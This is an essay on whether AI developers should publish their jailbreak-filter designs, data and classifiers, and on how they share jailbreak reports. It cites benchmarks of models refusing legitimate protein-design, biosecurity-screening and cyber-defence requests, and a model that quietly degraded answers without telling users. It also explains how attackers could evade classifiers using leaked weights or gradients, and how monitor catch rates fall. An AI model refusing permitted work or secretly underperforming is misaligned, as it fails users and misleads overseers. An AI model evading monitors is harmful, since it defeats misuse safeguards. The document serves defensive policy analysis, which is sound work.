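Attackers could learn much of a design without a paper. Anthropic and Google arrived at similar probes independently, and anyone who sees an answer stop halfway through can guess that something is checking it. The rest is hard to turn into an attack. An attacker who knows that a probe reads every exchange still doesn't know which requests it will miss. Engineers at companies without a good filter are best placed to use the information, since they already have a model and the staff to build a filter. If publication helps someone find a weakness, the developer can retrain the classifier on its own servers.

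For these reasons, publishing a design usually helps defenders more than attackers. The public challenge is modest evidence for this, since the defence lasted five days against people who could read how it worked. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the longer bounty before publication, but the questions, the prizes and probably the classifiers were different, so comparing the two doesn't measure the effect of publishing. Some details are more sensitive. For example, a list of the attacks a developer trained its filter to resist would also show which ones it left out.

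The weights and thresholds of a live classifier are much more dangerous to release, because attackers can use them immediately and have almost no other way to get them. In tests of Anthropic's latest system, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Suppose that nearly every failed attempt raises a flag and that the service bans an account after 20 flags. An attacker would then use up almost 10,000 accounts to make that many attempts. If he had his own copy of the classifier and ran 50 attempts a second, he could make them in just over an hour without anyone noticing. This comparison exaggerates his advantage, because he would still have to check on the real service that the model gave a useful answer, but he would avoid most of the risk of being caught.

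*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that an attacker can systematically evade any defence based on a single mechanism if he has access to its decision boundary or its gradients. Gradients show how each change to an input would affect the defence's score, so he can use them to guide his search.

A frontier developer would gain little from the weights, because a probe trained on Claude is useless on Gemini and the developer can train its own text classifier from a published recipe. A small company might benefit a lot, but the publishing developer could instead give it a classifier trained separately from the one protecting the developer's own service. Attackers can download that classifier too, so the small company should retrain it on its own examples and keep its threshold private. The threshold is the part of a classifier most like a secret key, because the company can change it at any time,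 but it gives weak protection because an attacker can estimate it by trial and error.

Training data is dangerous for a different reason. The examples used to train a weapons filter contain the answers it is meant to block. Some of those answers are probably wrong, but the developer would need experts to find out which. Although the developer can replace a classifier after somebody breaks it, it can't make people forget instructions or delete their copies. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about uranium enrichment research, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

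The comparison isn't exact, because harmful examples help other developers train filters. But most of the developers that matter can generate their own, as Astroware did for HaloGuard. Hall and colleagues also point out that withholding training data prevents outsiders from fully analysing an AI system, because the system's behaviour depends so much on that data.

The danger comes from the harmful half of the dataset, so a developer could still release the rest. Or it could publish only the filter's rules, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons. An attacker who reads them learns little more than which chemicals and which stages of a weapons project the filter covers.

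## What else speaks against publishing?

A developer might prefer to keep a filter's design private even if it accepts that publishing the design gives attackers little help. Its competitors would benefit without paying, and its staff may have more important work to do. It might also worry about speeding up the race between AI companies, or about leading other companies to refuse reasonable requests.

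### Safety as a selling point

Rich Barton-Cooper uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research proprietary for commercial reasons. He suggests several motives in *On closed-door AI safety research*. Business customers want reliable models, so a company may hope to be known as the only safe one. It may expect stricter laws and want to be the first able to comply. It may delay publication until the public cares more about safety, when the announcement would do more for its reputation. Or it may have found a defence that is too expensive to run, and want to avoid questions about why it isn't using that defence.

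The cost of running the latest filters is a weak reason to hide them, since Anthropic's adds only about 1% to computing costs. A reader of Barton-Cooper's post asked why customers would reward a company for doing safety research but not for publishing it. Customers who choose a supplier because it makes a catastrophe less likely are acting for everyone's benefit, and everyone benefits more when the supplier shares its methods. This argument doesn't apply to defences against prompt injection, because there customers are protecting themselves and gain nothing when other companies' assistants improve.

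Companies have published many defences against prompt injection, even though these are the defences they should be most tempted to keep secret. Meta released LlamaFirewall, OpenAI released its IH-Challenge dataset, and Google reported in detail how often attacks still succeed against Gemini. Companies may be withholding better defences, but the commercial motive for secrecy clearly doesn't stop all publication.

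### Why self-driving car companies withhold crash data

The best evidence of safety hoarding comes from another industry, self-driving vehicles. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations that work on these vehicles about why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes, even though sharing them could make every company's cars safer.

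The interviewees all saw the benefits of sharing. One said that many autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Yet none reported using outside crash data to design their vehicles, and most were unwilling to release their own data.

Privacy was a poor explanation for withholding crash data, because most of the companies already blurred people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect companies may use it as an excuse. The interviewees worried more about what competitors could learn. Crash data can show what a company counts as dangerous, how its machine learning system works and where its cars fail. It can also raise awkward questions about who is legally responsible for a crash.

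The data is also expensive to prepare. One company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling it. The interviewees accepted that road safety is a public good, but thought this work had made the data their companies' intellectual property. One called the data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market.

For a jailbreak filter, the closest equivalents to crash data are its training examples and the logs of successful attacks. These would show what the developer considers harmful and which jailbreaks had worked, and might even prove that its model had given someone dangerous instructions. A paper on a probe's design reveals much less. Based on the study, we would therefore expect AI companies to publish methods and withhold data, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

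The comparison is limited because, as Barton-Cooper points out, self-driving car companies can't deploy until they demonstrate safety, while AI companies face no such requirement. Safety is therefore a large part of what a self-driving car company sells, but few people choose a chatbot because it refuses dangerous requests. The study was also small, and the researchers found interviewees through their own contacts. They suspect that this favoured people who were willing to talk about company practices, in which case the industry may be even more secretive than it appears from the interviews.

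### When publishing still pays

Suppose a disaster involving a competitor's model would cost a developer $2 billion through stricter rules and lost public trust. If publishing a defence reduces the yearly chance of such a disaster from 2% to 1.9%, the developer saves an average of $2 million a year. That would easily cover the engineers' time writing a paper, but it might not make up for losing one large customer to a competitor that had copied the defence. A developer therefore gains most from publishing defences that customers don't consider when choosing a supplier, such as most weapons filters.

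A developer that publishes a defence may also profit from something it sells alongside the defence, as Nvidia can by giving away OpenShell and selling chips. Or it may save money by sharing development costs, as the companies behind ROOST do.

Stricter laws may give developers a reason to publish their defences as well as a reason to keep them secret. Sandhaus and colleagues note that self-driving car companies have a selfish interest in shaping the standards by which regulators and the public judge them. If a regulator based its rules on a published filter, that filter's developer would already comply, while a developer that had kept its own filter secret might have to rebuild it.

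Barton-Cooper also considers whether keeping defences private could do some good. A company that has to invent its own defences must hire a safety team. It will then probably understand those defences better and have fewer resources for making its models more capable. But a company that copies a filter still needs a team to retrain it, test it and choose its thresholds. He adds that embarrassing failures, such as Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, can increase the pressure for regulation. He limits this point to mistakes that aren't catastrophic, so it is a poor reason to withhold a filter on weapons questions.

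### Whether jailbreak resistance deserves priority

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophes. He expected future models to be able to help someone build a biological weapon. Users could jailbreak every leading model, and he thought the problem wouldn't be easy to solve, because research on it had progressed slowly for ten years.

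Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could manage this danger without making its models much more robust. Under his plan, the company would remove the most sensitive biology from its main model's training data. It would offer a separate biology model, at a higher price, to users who had proved their identity with something like a passport. Several different monitors would check the requests and answers. Some would see only the request or only the answer, which would make it harder to fool them all with one trick. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, and it would report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

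The plan works even with poor monitors, as long as an attacker has to make many requests. If he needs $n$ harmful requests and the monitors catch each one with probability $p$, the chance of catching him at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In Greenblatt's example, the monitors catch only 5% of harmful requests, but the attacker needs 100 such requests, so the company catches him 99.4% of the time.

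O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still depends on automated monitors. Without them, people would have to read everything, which he estimated would cost between $6.25 and $18.75 a month for each ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20. More robust monitors would let the company employ far fewer reviewers. Greenblatt agreed that better robustness would help considerably, but he didn't think it was strictly necessary.

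O'Gara and Greenblatt were closer on priorities than this suggests. O'Gara thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of AI safety researchers' work. Greenblatt thought most people could do more good by working to prevent AI systems from seizing power. He has also doubted that companies should prioritize jailbreak resistance over other concerns, except as practice for later problems.

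Several of their assumptions are out of date. Greenblatt assumed that a bioterrorist would need hundreds of requests, and that a company could tolerate about 100,000 criminal hacking requests before the damage reached $100 million, or $1,000 per request. He was imagining models that made human hackers cheaper to employ but weren't vastly better than them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. One request can now start an agent that works for hours, and a successful attack could easily do more than $1,000 of damage.

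If an attacker needs ten requests instead of 100, monitors that catch 5% of harmful requests will catch him only 40% of the time. To get back to 99.4%, they would have to catch about 40% of harmful requests. The drop may be smaller for agents, because they take many steps to complete a task and the company can check each one. But these figures hold only if each check is independent. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that fools every monitor once, it will probably fool them again, and Greenblatt says his plan would fail in this case. Robust monitors are therefore more important to the plan than his example suggests.

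Both men also assumed that the most dangerous models would be closed. They still are, but open-weight models now seem to catch up within months, which reduces the value of Greenblatt's plan as much as O'Gara's. Bans depend on identity checks, which Greenblatt doubted a company could require on its main service. OpenAI now verifies people who want its more permissive cybersecurity models, but a ban achieves much less if the user can open another ordinary account.

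In a footnote, Greenblatt thought it plausible that the first really dangerous models would be much more robust anyway. The best-protected ones are much more robust, but their developers had to work on this for a long time. Anthropic also now sends suspicious requests to a less capable model, a measure he listed as optional.

Greenblatt may have been right about priorities, but he was advising people on what research to start. Anthropic has already built its filters, and describing them takes much less effort than inventing them. A company that preferred his plan would still need monitors, which it could build more easily from published designs. His argument is a stronger reason not to spend months supporting everyone who wants to copy a defence.

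### Faster releases and reckless competitors

Better safeguards can let a company release a powerful model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This let it offer the model to people in other fields before it could reliably separate dangerous biology from the rest. According to Westfield's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

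If Anthropic publishes its filters, a competitor could use them to release a model sooner, and both companies might then feel pressure to move faster. But this only applies to a competitor that would otherwise have waited. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek released capable models with weak safeguards, so a better filter would have made those releases safer but no earlier. Publication is more likely to speed up careful companies, whose own rules require strong protection before a release.

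Some advocates of regulation argue that careful companies will adopt new safety research and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and continue at full speed. The reckless companies would then build better models, attract more investment and use those models to improve the next ones. Safety research could therefore increase the danger unless governments require all companies to adopt it.

Companies have adopted jailbreak defences very unevenly, which supports part of this argument. The claim that adopting a defence slows a company down is weaker.

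If a company's computing capacity triples every year, a filter that uses an extra 1% of all its computing sets the company back by about three days. Anthropic's 2025 filter, which added 23.7%, would set it back by about ten weeks on the same assumptions. Both figures are too high, because the filter adds to the computing needed to answer users but not to train models. They still show why publishing a filter that uses less computing could help careful companies keep up.

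Compute is only part of the cost, though. The filter also takes engineers' time, and the company may lose customers who get too many refusals. A biologist who can't use Fable 5 for her work may pay for Gemini instead. The argument therefore has some force for defences that annoy customers, but very little for a good defence against prompt injection, which makes an agent more useful to the people who pay for it.

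Strong safeguards don't seem to have held Anthropic back much so far, since it says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But this is the company's own claim about one kind of task, and more burdensome safeguards might still matter in a close race.

People who make this argument want governments to enforce safety standards. Publication would help, because a regulator can more easily require a filter if any company can read how to build one and what it costs.

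### Refusals of legitimate work

Filters that refuse very little ordinary traffic can still refuse a large share of one profession's requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent each of 141 requests for help with protein design to each of 19 models five times. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

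| Model | Refused for ordinary human proteins | Refused for the most dangerous proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals of the most dangerous requests were already at 100% and couldn't rise. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the two kinds of request apart.

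However, Weidener and colleagues didn't try to jailbreak the models. A developer may make a filter stricter to block disguised requests, and the benchmark couldn't measure that benefit. FAR.AI later found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, a newer model than the one that did so well in this test. The requests in the most dangerous group also had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't necessarily correct. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that applies AI to science, which presumably wants fewer refusals.

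Refusals can even interfere with safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models could screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 71 and 18 respectively. A laboratory that relied on either model would have had to screen nearly half the sequences some other way.

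Defenders of computer systems have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,390 requests from a contest in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. These figures include vague, unhelpful answers, which were counted as refusals.

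The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, but only 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements from the refused requests made the models more likely to help. Attackers can easily claim to have permission, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore such claims, but an honest explanation shouldn't count against the user.

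All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic deployed its classifiers, so these figures are poor evidence about current filters. Newer systems still make similar mistakes. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says its new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Westfield reports that Anthropic also said over 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never switched to the older model, so up to one in 20 did. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's earlier filter refused, because one session can contain many exchanges. But it suggests that a company copying the earlier filter shouldn't expect the same low refusal rate once it has a more dangerous model to protect.

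Refusal rates differ widely between models, so a protein designer refused by Claude can often get help from Gemini or Grok. She could lose this option if every company copied Anthropic's filter with the same settings, but a company can copy the filter's design and set its own threshold.

Developers could reduce this problem by publishing harmless test requests along with the filter. A company that copied the filter could then test which professions it refused before deploying it. Defenders would be worse off if the company copied the filter without the arrangements for verified users, because they would have no way around its refusals.

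### Filters that serve the company or the state

The owner of a filter decides what it blocks. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. According to Willison, Anthropic said in the model's system card that it would "limit effectiveness" for such requests without telling the user. Researchers, including some AI safety experts, objected strongly. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible, so that users would know when the service had switched them to an older model. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

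Anthropic was presumably worried about AI systems speeding up AI development, but the restriction could also hinder competitors and outside safety researchers. Other companies could use the same technique for purely commercial reasons. Users may never find out that they got a deliberately worse answer, whereas they can complain about a refusal or go elsewhere.

Governments could use published filters for censorship. Anthropic's method would work just as well if the list of forbidden subjects contained an opposition party instead of nerve agents. A censor using OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard would only have to write a new policy.

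However, censors don't need much help. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than foreign models do. A government that doesn't mind blocking innocent conversations can censor with a list of keywords. A better filter would mainly make fewer mistakes, which might make the censorship less annoying and so easier to maintain.

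Account monitoring seems more dangerous to spread than filters. Greenblatt's plan includes identity documents, human review of private conversations and reports to the police. He thinks companies should tell users not to expect privacy when they use powerful models. These measures might be reasonable against bioterrorists in a country with fair courts, but a government could use the same system to find and arrest its critics. A government could think of this without a paper from Anthropic, but ready-made tools would save it some work.

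Publishing the rules behind a filter offers some protection against abuse of the filter. Anyone can read Anthropic's chemical weapons constitution and check that it doesn't forbid criticism of Anthropic. The check only works if a company uses the rules it publishes, so outsiders would still need to test the live service with harmless questions to see which it refuses.

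## What can developers share without publishing it to everyone?

A developer that doesn't want attackers or censors to read about a defence can still share it privately with the few companies best placed to use it. Stein-Perlman suggested this in 2024 for details that work better when outsiders don't know them. The largest AI companies already have a private channel for this, though they seem to use it more to share news of attacks than to share defences.

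### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers from frontier AI. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six members in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Publications* page, Amazon and Meta were the last to join, in May 2024, so the agreement has applied to all six from the start.

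The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share with each other. These are vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to manipulate a model; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

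Sharing information about threats might make bans more effective, since a banned user can otherwise move to another service. If Anthropic caught a group trying to jailbreak Claude for help with nerve agents, it could warn OpenAI to look out for the same people. The Forum hasn't said whether its members exchange details of individual users. Doing so would raise privacy questions.

Defences are not on the list, but members have shared some anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" alongside vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes, with datasets for testing the models. It says the sharing has supported companies' efforts to make their models safer, but gives no figures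 and no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it.

Even news of an attack can help a company defend itself. The rapid-response method that Peng and colleagues tested needs only one example of a jailbreak. Suppose the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, and each company discovers it independently at a random time in the next 90 days, then needs three days to block it. An attacker who can switch services keeps access until the last company has blocked the jailbreak, after 75 days on average. If the first company to discover it tells the others at once, the average falls to 21 days.

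This assumes that every company acts on the warning. Google helped found the Forum and signed the agreement, yet more than a year later FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them were built from known techniques, so being told about attacks is evidently not enough. DeepSeek and the maker of Grok, the model that was cheapest to break, are not members of the Forum. In February, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

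Companies may be more willing to share defences against attacks that harm them. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on the answers their models give. If the account is right, rivals can exchange working defences through the Forum, at least against an attack that costs them all money.

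The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tiered scheme for reporting the results of biological safety tests to different audiences. It is meant to balance transparency against the risk of giving dangerous people information or ideas. A similar scheme could work for safeguards. The public might get a filter's design, other developers might also get the jailbreaks that had got past it, and nobody outside the company would get the live classifier.

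### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model from all its users. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

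After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Friday 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic said that evening that the order had arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time without details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison ran a script that repeatedly greeted Fable 5, and the model stopped answering at 9:59pm.

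The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Ordinary users had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before they lost access for about 19 days.

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the claim it was testing had lost it a product launch. It still trained a new classifier in response to the report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the government's testing centre, CAISI, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

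The settlement created a new way to share defences. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if it failed to. Anthropic has also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and give them the safeguards it builds in response for testing.

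Sharing information with the government helps other developers only if officials pass on what they learn. Anthropic has offered tests, tools and best practices that the government can apply across the industry.

The episode could also discourage sharing. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, but it isn't clear whether Amazon warned Anthropic before the government found out. A company that has seen a competitor's model taken off the market because of one report may hesitate to share weaknesses in its own models.

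### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

A jailbreak gets points for how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it gets level 0 and isn't scored further. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise that level, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the flaw, but can't lower it.

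Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would also rate 0. But Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, so that rating would not be independent support for its side.

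The Frontier Model Forum has since released Version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses four scores from zero to three. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the framework ranks successful cyber jailbreaks and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

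| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Makes the model about as capable of attacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
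| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain counts most because it also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a coding agent break into one popular brand of office router. No other available model does this as well, but a model without safeguards could do much more, so the capability gain might be 2. The jailbreak works only on several versions of that router, so scope might be 1. A novice only has to paste it in and wait, so deployment gets 3. Finding it took a specialist several weeks, so discovery gets 1. Severity is then 3 out of 6 and likelihood is 4 out of 6, for a total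 of 7 out of 12, presumably near the middle of the range.

If someone then posts the jailbreak online, the discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 9. If a free model later becomes equally good at breaking into these routers, the capability gain drops to zero and the rating also drops, no matter how easy the jailbreak is to use.

This follows from the point about the weakest provider, but it means each careless release lowers the rating of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. A company could cite the low rating as a reason not to fix its own model, and if its competitors did the same, the capability would stay available everywhere. The Forum seems aware of this danger, because it stresses that a rating of zero doesn't mean a flaw is harmless or that developers should ignore it.

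Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so they wouldn't help a company decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

### What happens when an outsider finds a jailbreak

The Forum's members can warn each other, but independent researchers find many of the jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these researchers have almost nowhere safe to report what they find. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both use bug bounties that require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

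Anthropic's NDA still applies after the company fixes a flaw, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to the effect on other companies. A jailbreak found in one model may work on several, but it isn't clear whether participants are allowed to warn the other developers or a government. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before anyone has fixed the models.

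An NDA makes sense while the developer is fixing the jailbreak. A permanent one is harder to defend, because the jailbreak no longer works on that developer's service after the fix. The best argument for longer secrecy is probably that the jailbreak might still work on other models. That is a reason to tell the developers of other closed models quickly, but the problem is harder to solve for open-weight models because their developers can't recall them.

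Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 shows that the company can manage without an NDA. The programme accepts reports from anyone, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and leaves them free to tell other affected companies, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the June suspension, because they see no sign that cyber risks are less serious than biological ones.

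Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method and no promise of a reply. SpaceXAI tells researchers to report jailbreaks by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

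Google is partly right about how long a fix takes, since Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers took about a year. But Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks. A developer can therefore block a particular jailbreak long before it fixes the underlying weakness, but it needs to read the report to do either.

Developers may also have legal reasons to avoid learning about risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter companies from documenting risks, because the records might later help prove negligence. This is speculation about motives, and a shortage of staff to answer messages would explain SpaceXAI's silence equally well.

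Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should partly expire after a fix, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms. They should also let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. They should accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm. They should regularly share jailbreak data and defence methods with each other, and disclose how much they use the Forum's agreement to do so.

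### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from researchers and grade them all by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, then give the developers a limited period to fix their models. Afterwards, the researcher could publish and collect a reward, and the clearinghouse would report how long each company took.

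Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute has coordinated this for the software industry since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, arranges fixes among all the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the usual embargo lasts a few months. No company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely just because it affects that company's product.

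Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI as an existing link between the two fields. Academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released the open-source tool in July 2026, and it passes reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. The project is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

The approach used for software won't transfer perfectly to AI. A programmer can usually check that a patch has removed a fault, but a retrained classifier may still miss a reworded version of the same attack. To publish safely, the clearinghouse would have to test each fix against variations of the attack as well as the original. It would also need experts to judge whether a model's answers about pathogens were accurate enough to be dangerous. Its files would hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for thieves and spies.

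Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could also securely host shared datasets for training classifiers, which CERT/CC's ordinary work doesn't require. This would let developers exchange data that is too dangerous to publish. Smaller companies would benefit most, if the clearinghouse trusted them with the data.

Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks himself, so both could benefit from a better-funded reporting system. Even so, their account of the existing programmes is detailed enough to be persuasive, and Anthropic's cyber programme shows that their main demands are practical. Getting the weakest companies to take part would be much harder. A developer that ignores emails about chemical weapons may ignore a clearinghouse too, unless a law or a large customer requires it to answer.

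### Legal duties to publish

Two sets of rules already require large developers to publish something about their safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model the chapter covers. Developers publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries should describe the safeguards at a high level, but developers can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

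California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

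Under either set of rules, Anthropic could write that it screens requests and answers with classifiers and leave out how it trained them. Another developer would learn little more than that the defence exists and roughly how it is designed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers wording that anyone may reuse in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the EU's Code. A company could use much of this wording without adopting any other developer's filter.

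SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such reporting from information-sharing because it usually goes one way, from industry to an authority, and only after an incident. A jailbreak that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has used to cause harm would not normally count as an incident under the law, so a competitor with the same weakness might not hear about it.

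Competition law seems unlikely to prevent companies from sharing defences. It forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition, such as price fixing, and sharing technical information about an attack doesn't do that. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and jailbreaks seem similar to those threats. Companies would run a greater risk if they agreed on how to use the information. For example, a regulator might object if four developers shared a classifier and all agreed on one threshold or one release date. If each chose its own threshold, they would still be competing to refuse fewer honest customers.

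The Frontier Model Forum says its system protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but doesn't explain how. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, so the Forum's members may still see some legal risk. They would presumably also welcome protection from lawsuits for other reasons.

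### Who receives what

The private channels mostly serve large companies and governments. The tutoring company that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model could not join the Forum's exchange, and it wouldn't hear about a jailbreak reported through a confidential bounty. It would depend on what developers chose to publish or the law required to be made public, even though it may need a ready-made defence more than any member of the Forum does. The clearinghouse could help if it counted such companies among the "affected parties", but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

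| Channel | Who receives what | How fast | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six members receive jailbreaks, threats and some safety methods | No stated deadline | SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, small companies and the public |
| Confidential bug bounties | The developer receives the jailbreak | When the researcher submits it | Everyone else, unless the developer consents |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anthropic receives the jailbreak, and the researcher may tell other affected developers | At once for developers, at an agreed time for the public | Researchers with jailbreaks in other subjects |
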